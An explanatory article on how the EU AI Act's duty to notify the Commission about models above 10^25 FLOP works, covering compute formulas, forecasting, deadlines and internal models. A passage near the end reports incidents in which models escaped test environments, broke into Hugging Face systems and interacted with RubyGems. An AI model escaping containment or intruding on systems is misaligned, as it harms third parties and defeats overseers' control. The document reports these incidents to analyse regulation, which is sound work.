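# Forecast and measured training compute in duties to notify regulators about AI models

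## What are compute notification duties, and why do some of them rest on forecasts?

A compute notification duty requires an AI developer to tell a regulator about a model because of how much computation goes into training it. The duty starts at a threshold, which is a set number of arithmetic operations. The main example in force is in the European Union's AI Act, whose rules on general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots) have applied since August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of it becoming known that the model will do so. A company can have good reason to expect this before most of the operations have been carried out, so the second trigger can rest on a forecast.

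The United States had a comparable duty under Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which has since been revoked. The order used a threshold of 10^26 operations and covered planned as well as ongoing development, as Heim explains in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024).

### Training compute and the EU threshold

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training runs text or other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, a little at a time. Each adjustment requires multiplications and additions, mostly on numbers with a decimal point, so training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second (989 TFLOP/s). A single H100 working steadily at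 40% of that peak would need about 800 years to perform 10^25 operations, so developers use thousands of chips at once.

In the EU the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Article 51(2) of the Act, in the consolidated text in *General-purpose AI models*, presumes that a model trained with more than this has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with such capabilities is classed as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Its provider (the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market) must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure against attack.

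According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can contest the presumption by submitting, with its notification, evidence that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The burden of producing that evidence falls on the provider. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them.

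Compute serves here as a stand-in for capability. The legislators described it as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" in the explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page. The evidence that compute tracks capability is decent but uneven. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports a strong correlation between the compute used in a model's first, long training stage and how well the model predicts the next piece of text. The relation is looser for later training, because a modest amount of compute can improve a particular skill a great deal. Compute's advantage over a test score is that a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test.

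The 10^25 threshold is old by the standards of the field. Erben and colleagues advised raising it to 10^26, arguing that 10^25 catches too many models, including some from earlier generations. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 did not change the threshold. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties, including through fines. Three weeks later its AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

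As a threshold ages, the developers who need a careful forecast change. A developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP can be wrong by a factor of five and still know that the model will pass 10^25. It is harder to predict whether smaller models with planned totals near the threshold will pass it.

### Two formulas

The guidelines offer two ways to calculate training compute. One starts from the design of the model:

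C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers split text. D includes repeats, so in one of the Commission's worked examples, a model that goes through 61 billion tokens 164 times has trained on about 10 trillion. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, takes about two: one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four. The approximation suits large "dense" language models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so using the full P would overstate their training compute.

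The other formula starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip, and U the utilisation, the share of that peak speed achieved during training. Utilisation is always well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and sit idle after faults. The Commission's example for a model trained on H100s assumes 50% utilisation.

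Both formulas work with planned values before a run and measured values after it, so a figure such as "9.6 × 10^24 FLOP" may be a forecast or a measurement, and readers can't tell which from the figure alone. The two methods' results also sometimes differ, by up to a factor of two according to Erben and colleagues.

Neither formula determines which compute to include. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data (training examples produced by an AI model), unless the data are publicly accessible. Unused samples count too, so if a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must include the compute for all 100. Providers may leave out compute for safety tests and other evaluations, and for research whose only benefit is what the staff learn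 from it. That last exclusion seems to cover most of the small trial runs that precede a large one.

### A hypothetical model

Suppose a developer plans a dense language model with 70 billion parameters and intends to train it on 20 trillion tokens. The first formula gives the compute for the pre-training run, the long first stage that builds the model's general abilities:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP

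The developer then moves to post-training, a usually shorter stage that teaches the model to follow instructions, for instance, or to reason through problems. The developer plans to spend 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP on post-training and the synthetic data used in it. The forecast total is therefore 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, 4% below the threshold. Pre-training on just under one trillion more tokens would close the remaining gap of 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

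The second formula shows how long the pre-training takes. The developer has 8,192 chips with a peak of 989 TFLOP/s each and expects 40% utilisation:

8,192 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 3.24 × 10^18 FLOP per second

Dividing 8.4 × 10^24 by that speed gives about 2.59 million seconds, or 30 days. The cluster performs 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so the gap between the plan and the threshold equals less than a day and a half of computing.

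The 30 days come to 5.9 million chip-hours. Pre-training alone would cost over $10 million at $1.80 per H100-hour, the price Heim assumed in 2024 and considered optimistic. The case for relying on forecasts depends heavily on the fact that nobody spends that much without a plan.

### From budget to release

A training project begins with a budget. Erben and colleagues place infrastructure planning 3 to 12 months before training starts. At that point the developer has a design concept, an approximate parameter count and an idea of how many chips it can get, so any forecast of total compute is very uncertain. One to three months before the run, the developer works out the architecture and the rough amount of data. It then runs small-scale experiments to test the design and choose its settings, and the results improve the estimate considerably.

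Reserving the chips narrows the estimate further, but a reservation only sets an upper limit on the compute available for training. If the developer of the hypothetical model booked its 8,192 chips for 60 days, to leave room for restarts and other projects, the booking would allow about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well over the threshold, even though the model's planned total is below it. The final configuration, meaning the model's size, the dataset and the chips committed to this particular run, is better evidence. Erben and colleagues think developers have high-confidence estimates once this is settled. They are less sure when that happens, placing it between a few days and two weeks before training in one passage, one to three weeks before in another, and three to four weeks before in a recommendation. This spread is not surprising, since developers publish little about their planning.

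Once the pre-training run starts, the developer can measure the compute already spent. For the hypothetical model, this total rises in a nearly straight line as long as utilisation holds steady. The forecast now covers only the remaining work, and gets more reliable as that work shrinks. Thirty days is short for a run of this kind; Erben and colleagues give two to six months as typical for leading models.

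| Point in the project | Forecast of the total (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | rough estimate only | 0 |
| Chips committed, plan final | 9.6 × 10^24 | 0 |
| Day 15 of pre-training | 9.6 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| End of pre-training, day 30 | 9.6 × 10^24 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| End of post-training | no longer needed | 9.6 × 10^24, the final total |

The table assumes that the project goes to plan, and post-training is the least certain part of that plan. It takes an eighth of all compute in the hypothetical project, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that learned to reason through heavy post-training. With that share, the same pre-training run would bring the total to 10.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

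Developers continue to train models that are already on the market, so the compute total at release is not always final. Recital 111 refers to work done "prior to deployment", which suggests that the count stops at release. In its guidelines, however, the Commission treats further development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle and expects the provider to monitor the total throughout. On that reading, a model could cross the threshold months after customers began using it. The two texts are not fully consistent, and neither is binding.

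### Why a legislator might want notice before training ends

Waiting for the final compute total would give more certainty, but the drafters of the AI Act also wanted early warning. In *Recital 112* (artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the official text), they reason that training takes considerable planning, with compute allocated in advance, so providers can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. Early notice lets the AI Office anticipate which models are about to reach the market and lets the provider start talking to it. The drafters thought this especially important for open-source models, because compliance measures are harder to carry out once anyone can download the model.

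Heim adds that some precautions, such as security strong enough to stop someone stealing the model, are useful only if they are in place during training. A threshold that can be applied in advance lets developers know when to take these precautions.

A regulator notified before training receives only an estimate of the compute. There are no test results yet, so the provider can do little more to predict the model's abilities than compare it with existing models and extrapolate from smaller ones. Erben and colleagues concede that information from this stage may have limited value for assessing risk, and they suggest a short first notice followed by fuller ones when training is complete and when the model is finished. The estimate can also turn out to be wrong, because the provider may cancel the run or stop it early, leaving the regulator with a notification for a model that never crosses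 the threshold.

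## When does the EU's two-week clock start?

Article 52(1) of the AI Act sets out the EU's duty to notify. In the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider whose model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks start when the requirement "is met" or when "it becomes known that it will be met".

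A provider must give notice without delay, and within two weeks at most. A provider that has its figures ready on the first day has no obvious right to wait until the fourteenth. Neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines gives an example of a notice that came within two weeks but was still too late, so most providers will probably treat the two weeks as their deadline.

The condition that "is met" is the one in Article 51(1)(a), that the model has high-impact capabilities. Compute comes in only through the presumption in Article 51(2). Taken alone, Article 52(1) would start the clock when a model acquires certain capabilities, which would be very hard to date. Recital 112 deals with this problem by tying the clock, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, to "the requirements that lead to the presumption", which means the compute threshold. The Commission takes the same view in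 its guidelines, and adds that compute thresholds are the only such requirements until it adopts other benchmarks. The first event therefore happens when the running total of training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and a provider with decent logs can date it to the day.

The second event, learning that a model will cross the threshold, depends on a forecast. Normally a provider will learn this before the same model crosses, and Article 52(1) has no rule for when both events happen. The sensible inference is that the earlier event starts the clock and the later one doesn't restart it. Otherwise a provider that knew in March could wait until its running total crossed the threshold in June, and including knowledge as a separate event would have no effect.

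According to recital 112, planning and the "upfront allocation of compute resources" let providers know early. That supports requiring notice at some point before training ends, but doesn't by itself support requiring it before training begins. The Commission's guidelines reach that further conclusion by adding that the planning and allocation take place before the large pre-training run starts, so providers should estimate their total compute before then. This is reasonable for a developer with a fixed plan, but a developer can allocate chips before deciding how much chip time a particular model will use.

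### Can anyone know that a threshold will be met?

Strictly speaking, people can only know things that are true. If a developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and cancels it in the second week, the model never meets the threshold. The developer may have believed that it would, but nobody can have known it. On this strict reading, the clock never started, and if the developer notified the Commission, it did so without being obliged to. The reading also means that a developer can't tell during a run whether the clock has started, because that depends on whether the run will reach the threshold.

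The European Commission's guidelines set a looser test than the Act. A provider may have to notify before training is complete if it "can reasonably foresee" that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the requirement, whereas the Act's wording requires knowledge that the model "will" meet it. Under the guidelines, a provider could therefore have to notify about a model that never meets the requirement.

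There is a good textual case against the softer test. In Article 52(1), the legislators wrote "known" and "will". They included "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" in the Act's definition of systemic risk, so they could have written "reasonably foreseeable" in Article 52(1) if they had wanted foreseeability to start the clock. Breaching the duty can also lead to a fine, and a company should be able to tell from the law itself when it is in breach. The guidelines are non-binding and can't extend the duty. The Commission's wording also varies. In an FAQ on its AI Act Service Desk, it starts the two weeks when "the provider knows that the model will exceed this threshold", with no mention of likelihood. Its *General FAQ* on the guidelines repeats the Act's "becomes known".

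The strict reading makes the second event redundant. Until the running total crosses the threshold, a hardware failure or a change of mind could still stop the run, so no one can be certain before the crossing, and by then the first event has already started the clock. EU courts tend to avoid readings that leave part of a provision without effect, and they give weight to a law's purpose. Recital 112 states the purpose here, which is to let the AI Office anticipate which models are coming. A notice that can never fall due before the crossing would serve that purpose badly.

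Ordinary usage suggests a reading between these two, in which it is "known" that a model will meet the threshold once the provider has a settled plan that would take it there. Similarly, a person with a ticket and a packed bag can say she knows she'll be in Lisbon on Friday, even though the airline might cancel the flight. This reading stays close to the legislators' words and keeps the second event from being redundant. It is also more demanding than "reasonably likely". Suppose a developer is still choosing between a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and one of 1.3 × 10^25, and puts the odds at fifty-fifty. It is arguably reasonably likely that the model will cross the threshold, but it would be odd to say that anyone knows it will.

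The settled-plan reading seems to fit Article 52(1) best, though it is an inference from the text and no court appears to have ruled on the point. For most large models, it leads to the same result as the Commission's test. After stating that test, the Commission gives providers a simpler instruction to compare their estimated total with the threshold and notify if the estimate meets it. A developer with a final plan of 5 × 10^25 FLOP has to notify under either approach.

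The "reasonably likely" standard and the simpler instruction can give different results for undecided projects and for forecasts close to 10^25 FLOP. The Commission does not define "reasonably likely" as a probability, so the phrase could cover a model whose best estimate is slightly below the threshold. Under the simpler instruction, the provider of that model only has to keep monitoring its compute. The hypothetical developer from the previous section, with its forecast of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, is in this position. The 30% error margin that the Commission allows for estimates further complicates such cases.

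### Whose knowledge, and on which day?

The phrase "it becomes known" doesn't specify who has to know, but it probably means the provider. The provider must notify, recital 112 is about what providers are able to know, and the Commission's FAQ names the provider. If a chip supplier or an outside analyst worked out before the provider that a model would pass the threshold, that probably wouldn't start the clock.

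A provider is usually a company, though, and people in a company know different things. The engineers who set the number of training tokens know the total before the board does, and the legal department may hear of it last. If only the lawyers' knowledge counted, a company could delay the start of the clock by not telling them. The Commission's wording, "can reasonably foresee", helps prevent this because it covers whatever the company could have worked out from information it already had, although it would still be necessary to prove what information that was.

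It is also unclear whether a developer is a provider before release, because the Act's definition of a provider includes placing the model on the market. *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, an AI Office working paper of April 2025, quotes recital 97, under which the obligations "should apply once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market". On that basis, a developer could argue that the two-week period does not start until the day of release.

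The argument is hard to reconcile with recital 112, since a notice sent after release can't help the AI Office anticipate the release. In *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick also takes the guidelines to be explicit that notification may be due before training is complete, and therefore before the model reaches the market.

This early duty makes sense only for a developer that intends to release the model in the EU, and the Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly refers to models "to be placed on the EU market". If a developer trains a model for the American market and decides six months later to launch it in the EU, the two weeks would seem not to start before that decision, though the Act doesn't address this case.

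As for the day on which knowledge arises, the project timeline offers several candidates:

- **Budget approval.** The developer intends to train a large model, but has only a rough idea of the total. Unless the budget is far above what 10^25 FLOP would cost, this is too early for "known".
- **Chip reservation.** This is the closest match to "upfront allocation of compute resources" in recital 112. But the hypothetical developer booked enough chip time to pass the threshold, while its plan stays below it. If the reservation counted as knowledge, the developer would have to report a model that it doesn't expect to cross.
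- **Final plan.** The developer has settled the model's size, the data and the chips for the run. On the settled-plan reading, the clock starts here if the planned total is over the threshold.
- **Start of the pre-training run.** By this point, according to the guidelines, the provider should already have made its estimate.

The choice between the last two starting points can determine whether the Commission learns of a model before training begins. Suppose the hypothetical developer's plan instead totalled 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and became final three weeks before the run. If the clock starts when the plan becomes final, the notice is due a week before training begins. If it starts on the first day of the run, the notice is due two weeks into training, when the cluster has performed 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the total.

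The Commission says the estimate must come before the training run but does not specify how long before. It tells providers to notify "following this estimation", which could tempt a company to delay the estimate as long as possible. The foreseeability test should prevent this, since a company can foresee a result it has chosen not to calculate.

*EU AI Act*, a client note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, goes further than the guidelines. It calls for providers to notify the Commission "prior to training the model" if they can reasonably foresee that it will meet the requirement. The Commission asks for the estimate before the run, but the notification may follow up to two weeks later, when the run may already have started.

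### From pre-training compute to total compute

The Commission's position on what to forecast changed during 2025. In its April working paper, the AI Office proposed that providers estimate only the pre-training compute before starting the run, and notify the Commission if that figure alone met the threshold. The Office accepted that the cumulative amount might be larger, but considered that pre-training still made up the vast majority of it in the most advanced models. It also conceded that "providers may not know before they begin pre-training what this amount will be".

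In the final guidelines of July, the Commission asks for the cumulative amount, again before the pre-training run starts. It dropped the concession about what providers may not know and added a test of what a provider "can reasonably foresee". In April the AI Office had written only of when a provider "is expected to know". The Commission doesn't explain either change, but they are consistent, because a duty to notify based on cumulative compute needs a standard weaker than knowledge if a provider can't strictly know that figure in advance. The July text also allows a 30% margin of error, whereas in April the AI Office had presumed approximations valid if they changed the result by less than 5%.

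Orrick's comparison of the two texts mistakenly lists the notification duty as "not addressed in detail" in the working paper. The paper sets out the pre-training test in a passage headed "When should it be counted?", and readers who overlook that passage can easily miss the change.

A cumulative forecast is harder because post-training compute is fixed later than pre-training compute. Once a developer has settled the number of parameters and tokens, it can calculate pre-training compute by multiplication. But in post-training, a team may continue reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a score) for as long as the model keeps improving, and it can't tell how long that will be until it has a pre-trained model. The provider must also guess how many synthetic data samples it will reject, because the compute used to generate them counts too. On the Commission's broad view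 of a model's lifecycle, the total can grow even after release, through updates that nobody has designed when pre-training begins.

The hypothetical model shows the effect.

| Plan | April test: pre-training only | July test: cumulative total |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 8.4 × 10^24, no notice before the run | 9.6 × 10^24, no notice before the run |
| Same pre-training, with post-training at 20% of the total | 8.4 × 10^24, no notice before the run | 10.5 × 10^24, notice due |

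Under the original plan, neither test requires a notice, but counting cumulative compute shrinks the margin from 16% to 4%. The cumulative forecast also depends on its least reliable part, the estimate for post-training and its synthetic data. If these take a third more compute than planned, 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^24, the total reaches the threshold.

With the heavier post-training plan, the tests produce different results. Under the April proposal, the developer would start its run without notifying the Commission, but would still have to monitor its actual and expected compute and notify once it knew that the cumulative total would cross the threshold. If it settled its post-training plan only after the 30 days of pre-training, the Commission would learn of the model more than a month later than under the July text.

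A pre-training test would miss models that owe much of their ability to post-training, and the July approach is better at catching them. But it requires providers to estimate the compute for work they haven't planned in detail, and some of those estimates will be little more than guesses. A provider whose pre-training alone exceeds 10^25 FLOP is no worse off, since it has to notify under either test.

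The July 2025 text appears to be current. The Danish version of the official download page, the European Commission's *Retningslinjer for omfanget af forpligtelser for udbydere af AI-modeller til almen brug* (2025), gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date and listed no revised version in April 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update of 30 July 2026, dates the guidelines to both 18 July 2026 and 28 April 2026. Both dates look like errors, since the firm describes the same content and the official document is dated 18 July 2025. The Commission has reserved the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines in light of experience, so a provider should check the official page before relying on them.

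### What the provider has to send

Article 52(1) requires the notification to include the information needed to demonstrate that the requirement "has been met". This wording fits a model that has already crossed the threshold but doesn't fit one still in planning, because nobody can demonstrate that a future condition has been met. The mismatch goes back at least to the provisional agreement on the Act. Algolia's *Article 52b*, an unofficial copy of that text under its old numbering, already has a trigger in the future tense and a demonstration in the past tense.

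A provider could argue from the wording that a full notification is impossible, and so not due, until the model crosses the threshold. That would again deprive the second event of any effect. The Commission addresses this in its guidelines by asking for evidence of the estimate, so that the provider in effect demonstrates that its forecast meets the threshold. The provider should state the amount of compute that triggered the duty, in FLOP and to two significant figures (the Commission's example is 2.3 × 10^25), and explain how it arrived at that figure, including any approximations it made where precise information wasn't available.

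The core of a notification for the hypothetical model with heavier post-training could fit in a few lines. The developer would report 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, rounded from 10.5 × 10^24. It would explain that it calculated pre-training compute as 6 × P × D, with 70 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, and assumed post-training would take a fifth of the total. The Commission could check the multiplication at once, but a short description would give it little with which to test the post-training assumption, which determines whether the model crosses the threshold.

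Because of the rounding, a provider that expects 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP would report 1.0 × 10^25. The presumption applies only above 10^25, so the reported figure alone would not show that the model meets the requirement. The provider would have to make clear in its description of the method that the model does.

Notifying early also leaves a provider with less evidence if it wants to argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Under Article 52(2), it may present those arguments "with its notification", but before training it has no test results to support them. In its guidelines, the Commission therefore accepts forecast benchmark results, such as ones extrapolated from smaller models. The Commission says in its FAQ that it may also consider new information that the provider submits after the notification.

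Providers send the notification to the AI Office through EU SEND, a secure platform for exchanging documents, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

### Counting the two weeks

The general rules for EU time limits are in the Council's *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971). The day of the event that starts a period is not counted as part of it. The period includes weekends and public holidays, but if it would end on one of them, it runs until the end of the next working day.

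Since 10 August 2026, Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) has also set a rule specific to the AI Act. Time limits under the Act follow the 1971 rules, except that they begin on the first *working* day after the event. If a provider settles a plan above the threshold on Friday 4 September 2026, its two weeks begin on Monday 7 September and end at midnight on Monday 21 September. Under the 1971 rules alone, they could end as early as Friday 18 September.

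This newer rule may not cover the notification duty. The Commission adopted the regulation under powers that concern model evaluations and fines, and its stated subject is limited to those. But Article 12 is worded more broadly and covers time limits under the AI Act in general. A cautious provider would use the earlier date.

It would also avoid sending the notice on the last day. Under Article 14 of the same regulation, digital documents need a qualified electronic signature, and they count as received on the day the Commission sends its acknowledgement. A document counts as not received if the file doesn't open or the Commission can't verify the signature, though the Commission must give the sender a chance to correct the problem. If Article 14 applies to notifications and the deadline depends on receipt, a provider that uploads its notice on the final evening could be late.

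The first two-week period began for many providers on 2 August 2025, when the rules on general-purpose models started to apply. Some developers had by then trained models above the threshold but not yet released them. In its guidelines, the Commission expected a notice within two weeks of that date from any provider that had trained, was training or was planning to train a model with systemic risk for later release in the EU. The two weeks ended on Saturday 16 August, so the 1971 rules extended them to Monday 18 August. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission acknowledges in its FAQ that a release under a new name may still benefit from the later date, because later versions count as the same model.

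The 2025 transitional passage covered providers that were only "planning" to train, so a company with firm plans for a December run had to notify in August. The guidelines' general instruction lets a provider wait until shortly before the run to make its estimate. If the Commission meant the transitional passage literally, it thinks a provider can know months before training starts, as soon as the plan is firm enough, that the model will meet the threshold. But the passage is short and covers a single fortnight in which the Commission had no power to impose fines, so it is weak evidence of how the Commission would read "becomes known" in a dispute today.

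## What does a forecast trigger, and what waits until the threshold is crossed?

A provider must send a notice if it forecasts that a model's training compute will exceed 10^25 FLOP, but the forecast alone doesn't make the planned model a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's guidelines, that classification begins when the model has high-impact capabilities or when the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The safety duties that come with the classification begin at the same time.

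The Act's wording supports this split. Article 51(1) covers a model that "has" high-impact capabilities. Providers have to look ahead only for the notice, because the phrase "it becomes known that it will be met" appears in Article 52(1) and Article 51(1) has nothing like it.

In the earlier example, the developer plans to use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and must give notice a week before training begins. At the cluster's speed, the running total passes 10^25 on day 36, so the Commission would have about six weeks' warning before the safety duties start. Under the plan with heavier post-training, which totals 10.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the model would cross the threshold only about three quarters of the way through post-training, when it is nearly finished.

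Article 52 does not require the provider to wait for an answer before starting or continuing the run. In practice, the notice starts a discussion with the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" with the provider about its practices, and to use its formal powers where those are not enough.

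Under the guidelines, the safety duties have different starting dates depending on how a model comes to be classified:

| Event | Effect on the safety duties |
|---|---|
| Forecast above the threshold | None yet; the provider must notify |
| Running total passes 10^25 FLOP | They begin |
| Commission rejects the provider's arguments against classification | They apply from the crossing |
| Commission accepts those arguments | They end when it informs the provider |
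| Commission designates a model whose provider failed to notify | They apply from the crossing |
| Commission designates a model on wider criteria, such as its reach | They begin when it informs the provider |

A provider that fails to notify the Commission therefore doesn't postpone its duties, and it risks a fine. But the European Commission's text of Article 52(1) lets the Commission designate an unnotified model only if the model is "presenting systemic risks". If a provider skips the early notice and its model is still below the threshold, it seems the Commission couldn't designate the model yet.

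A company that modifies someone else's model follows the same two steps with a different threshold. If the original is a model with systemic risk and the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, the European Commission treats the company as the provider of a new model with systemic risk. The company must notify once it knows it will pass that third. If it can neither find out nor estimate the original's compute, it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP instead, about 3.3 × 10^24.

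### Do the safety duties reach back to the first day of training?

The Commission hasn't been consistent about when the safety duties begin. Elsewhere in the guidelines, it expects providers to assess and reduce systemic risks continuously throughout a model's lifecycle, which it considers to begin at the start of the large pre-training run. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission repeated this to the news site Tech Policy Press, saying that the obligations apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

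For a model planned at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the two positions differ over the first fifth of the run. For the hypothetical model with heavier post-training, they differ over all of pre-training and most of the training that follows.

The two passages are compatible if the lifecycle duties, which apply to providers of models with systemic risk, begin when the model crosses the threshold and last until its retirement. The start of pre-training would then matter only for deciding which later versions count as the same model. Alternatively, a provider with a forecast above the threshold could have the full set of duties from the first day of pre-training. The September statement points to this second reading, but Article 51(1) doesn't, because a model a few days into training has no high-impact capabilities and hasn't used enough compute for the presumption.

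The later date looks like the better reading of the law, but the Commission seems to expect the earlier one. A provider would be unwise to wait until the later date to prepare. It can't protect a model against theft after someone has copied it, and if it has no risk assessment on the day the model crosses the threshold, it is in breach from that day.

### Can the duty bind an unfinished model?

Read literally, several provisions exclude a model in training from the Act. Article 2(1)(a), in the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". The definition of a provider also refers to placing on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market.

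The Article 3(63) exclusion is narrower than it first appears. It concerns models that people *use for* development, and a model halfway through pre-training is the thing they are developing. The exclusion better fits small trial models, which a team trains to learn something and then discards. A developer could reply that a half-trained model is a prototype in the ordinary sense, and the text doesn't clearly rule that out.

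Article 2(8) is harder to overcome, because it exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before they reach the market, and training is plainly a development activity. The forecast trigger in Article 52(1) would still have a use under this reading, since a provider that has already released a model and plans to train it further could learn in advance that it will cross the threshold.

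Recital 112 is the best evidence against applying the exemption to notification, since the AI Office can't anticipate releases if the duty covers only models already on the market. But a recital can't override an article, so the argument also depends on the two-step structure. A duty to notify doesn't regulate training, because the developer may train whatever it likes, as fast as it likes, provided it tells the Commission about a product it intends to sell. The law can therefore exempt training and still require information about the product.

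That defence works for the notice but much less well for the safety duties, which would directly govern how a developer handles a model during training. So there is a reasonable case that the duty to notify based on a forecast applies to a developer that intends to release its model in the EU, and a weaker case that the safety duties apply to that developer before release.

In August 2025, the European Commission expected notice even from providers that were only planning to train a model, although it says a model's lifecycle begins with the pre-training run. Those models didn't yet exist in any form. Their connection to the AI Act was the provider's intention to place them on the market.

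There is less agreement outside the Commission. Soares quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who thinks it is unsettled how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model before its release. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, built around a product's entry into the market. Gori's comments concern enforcement powers, but the same doubt affects the notice. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but these remedies have little effect on a model that has no customers.

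The question matters less for many leading developers because they have signed the *Code of Practice* (unofficial copy in Zacherl, 2025), a voluntary document that sets out one way to comply with the Act. Signatories accept that they should manage systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development before it reaches the market. A signatory that contested an early duty in court would have to explain why it had accepted this principle. However, the Code can't extend the Act, and a developer that hasn't signed is free to contest an early duty.

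### Models that stay inside the company

Some models reach the market late or never. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). Other models may stay in-house permanently, for example to help researchers build their successors. Pistillo analyses the arguments on each side and calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal use.

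The European Commission's guidelines count some internal uses of a model as placing it on the market, even if the model is never released. Their examples include using a model for internal processes that are "essential" to something the company supplies to others or that affect people's rights in the EU. A company has therefore probably placed an unreleased model on the market if it runs its paid customer service on the model, but probably not if its researchers only run experiments on it.

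A model that trains other models falls between these cases. Suppose a developer spends 10^26 FLOP on an internal model, uses its output to train a smaller one (distillation) with a total of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and sells only the smaller one. Under the guidelines, the smaller model's total includes the compute for generating the training examples but not the compute for training the internal model, so it stays below the threshold. Whether the developer must give any notice depends on whether its use of the internal model was "essential" for providing the smaller one. The Commission hasn't addressed this case, and says only that its examples need a case-by-case assessment.

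The forecast duty can therefore require a developer to forecast both compute and use. A developer may know precisely how many operations it will perform without knowing whether it will release the model.

During an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) notes that, by OpenAI's own account, a research model kept for internal use had the broadest confirmed role in the incident, and warns companies against assuming that models they never release fall outside the Act.

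In October, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report of this incident but may not require one for future incidents. OpenAI had reported it to the AI Office. The duty to report serious incidents is one of those that apply only once a model is classified as having systemic risk, so if an internal model is never classified that way, its provider may have no duty to report, however serious the incident.

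The Commission's conduct suggests that it takes a broad view. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an earlier incident, in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages. But this is weak evidence of the Commission's view on unreleased models unless the models involved were unreleased, and the Commission has published no legal reasoning on the point.

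### Contesting the classification before training

A provider that expects to cross the threshold can argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, will present no systemic risk. The most promising way is to show that the model won't have high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's standard for these capabilities rises as the best models improve, while the compute threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP, so a model just over the threshold should get easier to defend each year. The Commission also considers how far the model's total training compute exceeds the threshold, which helps a provider planning 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP more than one planning 10^26.

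The Commission accepts forecast benchmark results before training, and a developer can produce them with a scaling analysis. The developer trains several smaller models with the same design, plots their benchmark scores against their training compute, and extends the curve to the compute planned for the full model. The Commission strongly advises adding any other information relevant to the model's capability, including its architecture, number of parameters, training techniques and the tools it is expected to use.

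Such a curve predicts the results of pre-training better than those of post-training, so a provider could forecast its pre-trained model's scores quite well and still be wrong about the finished model's scores.

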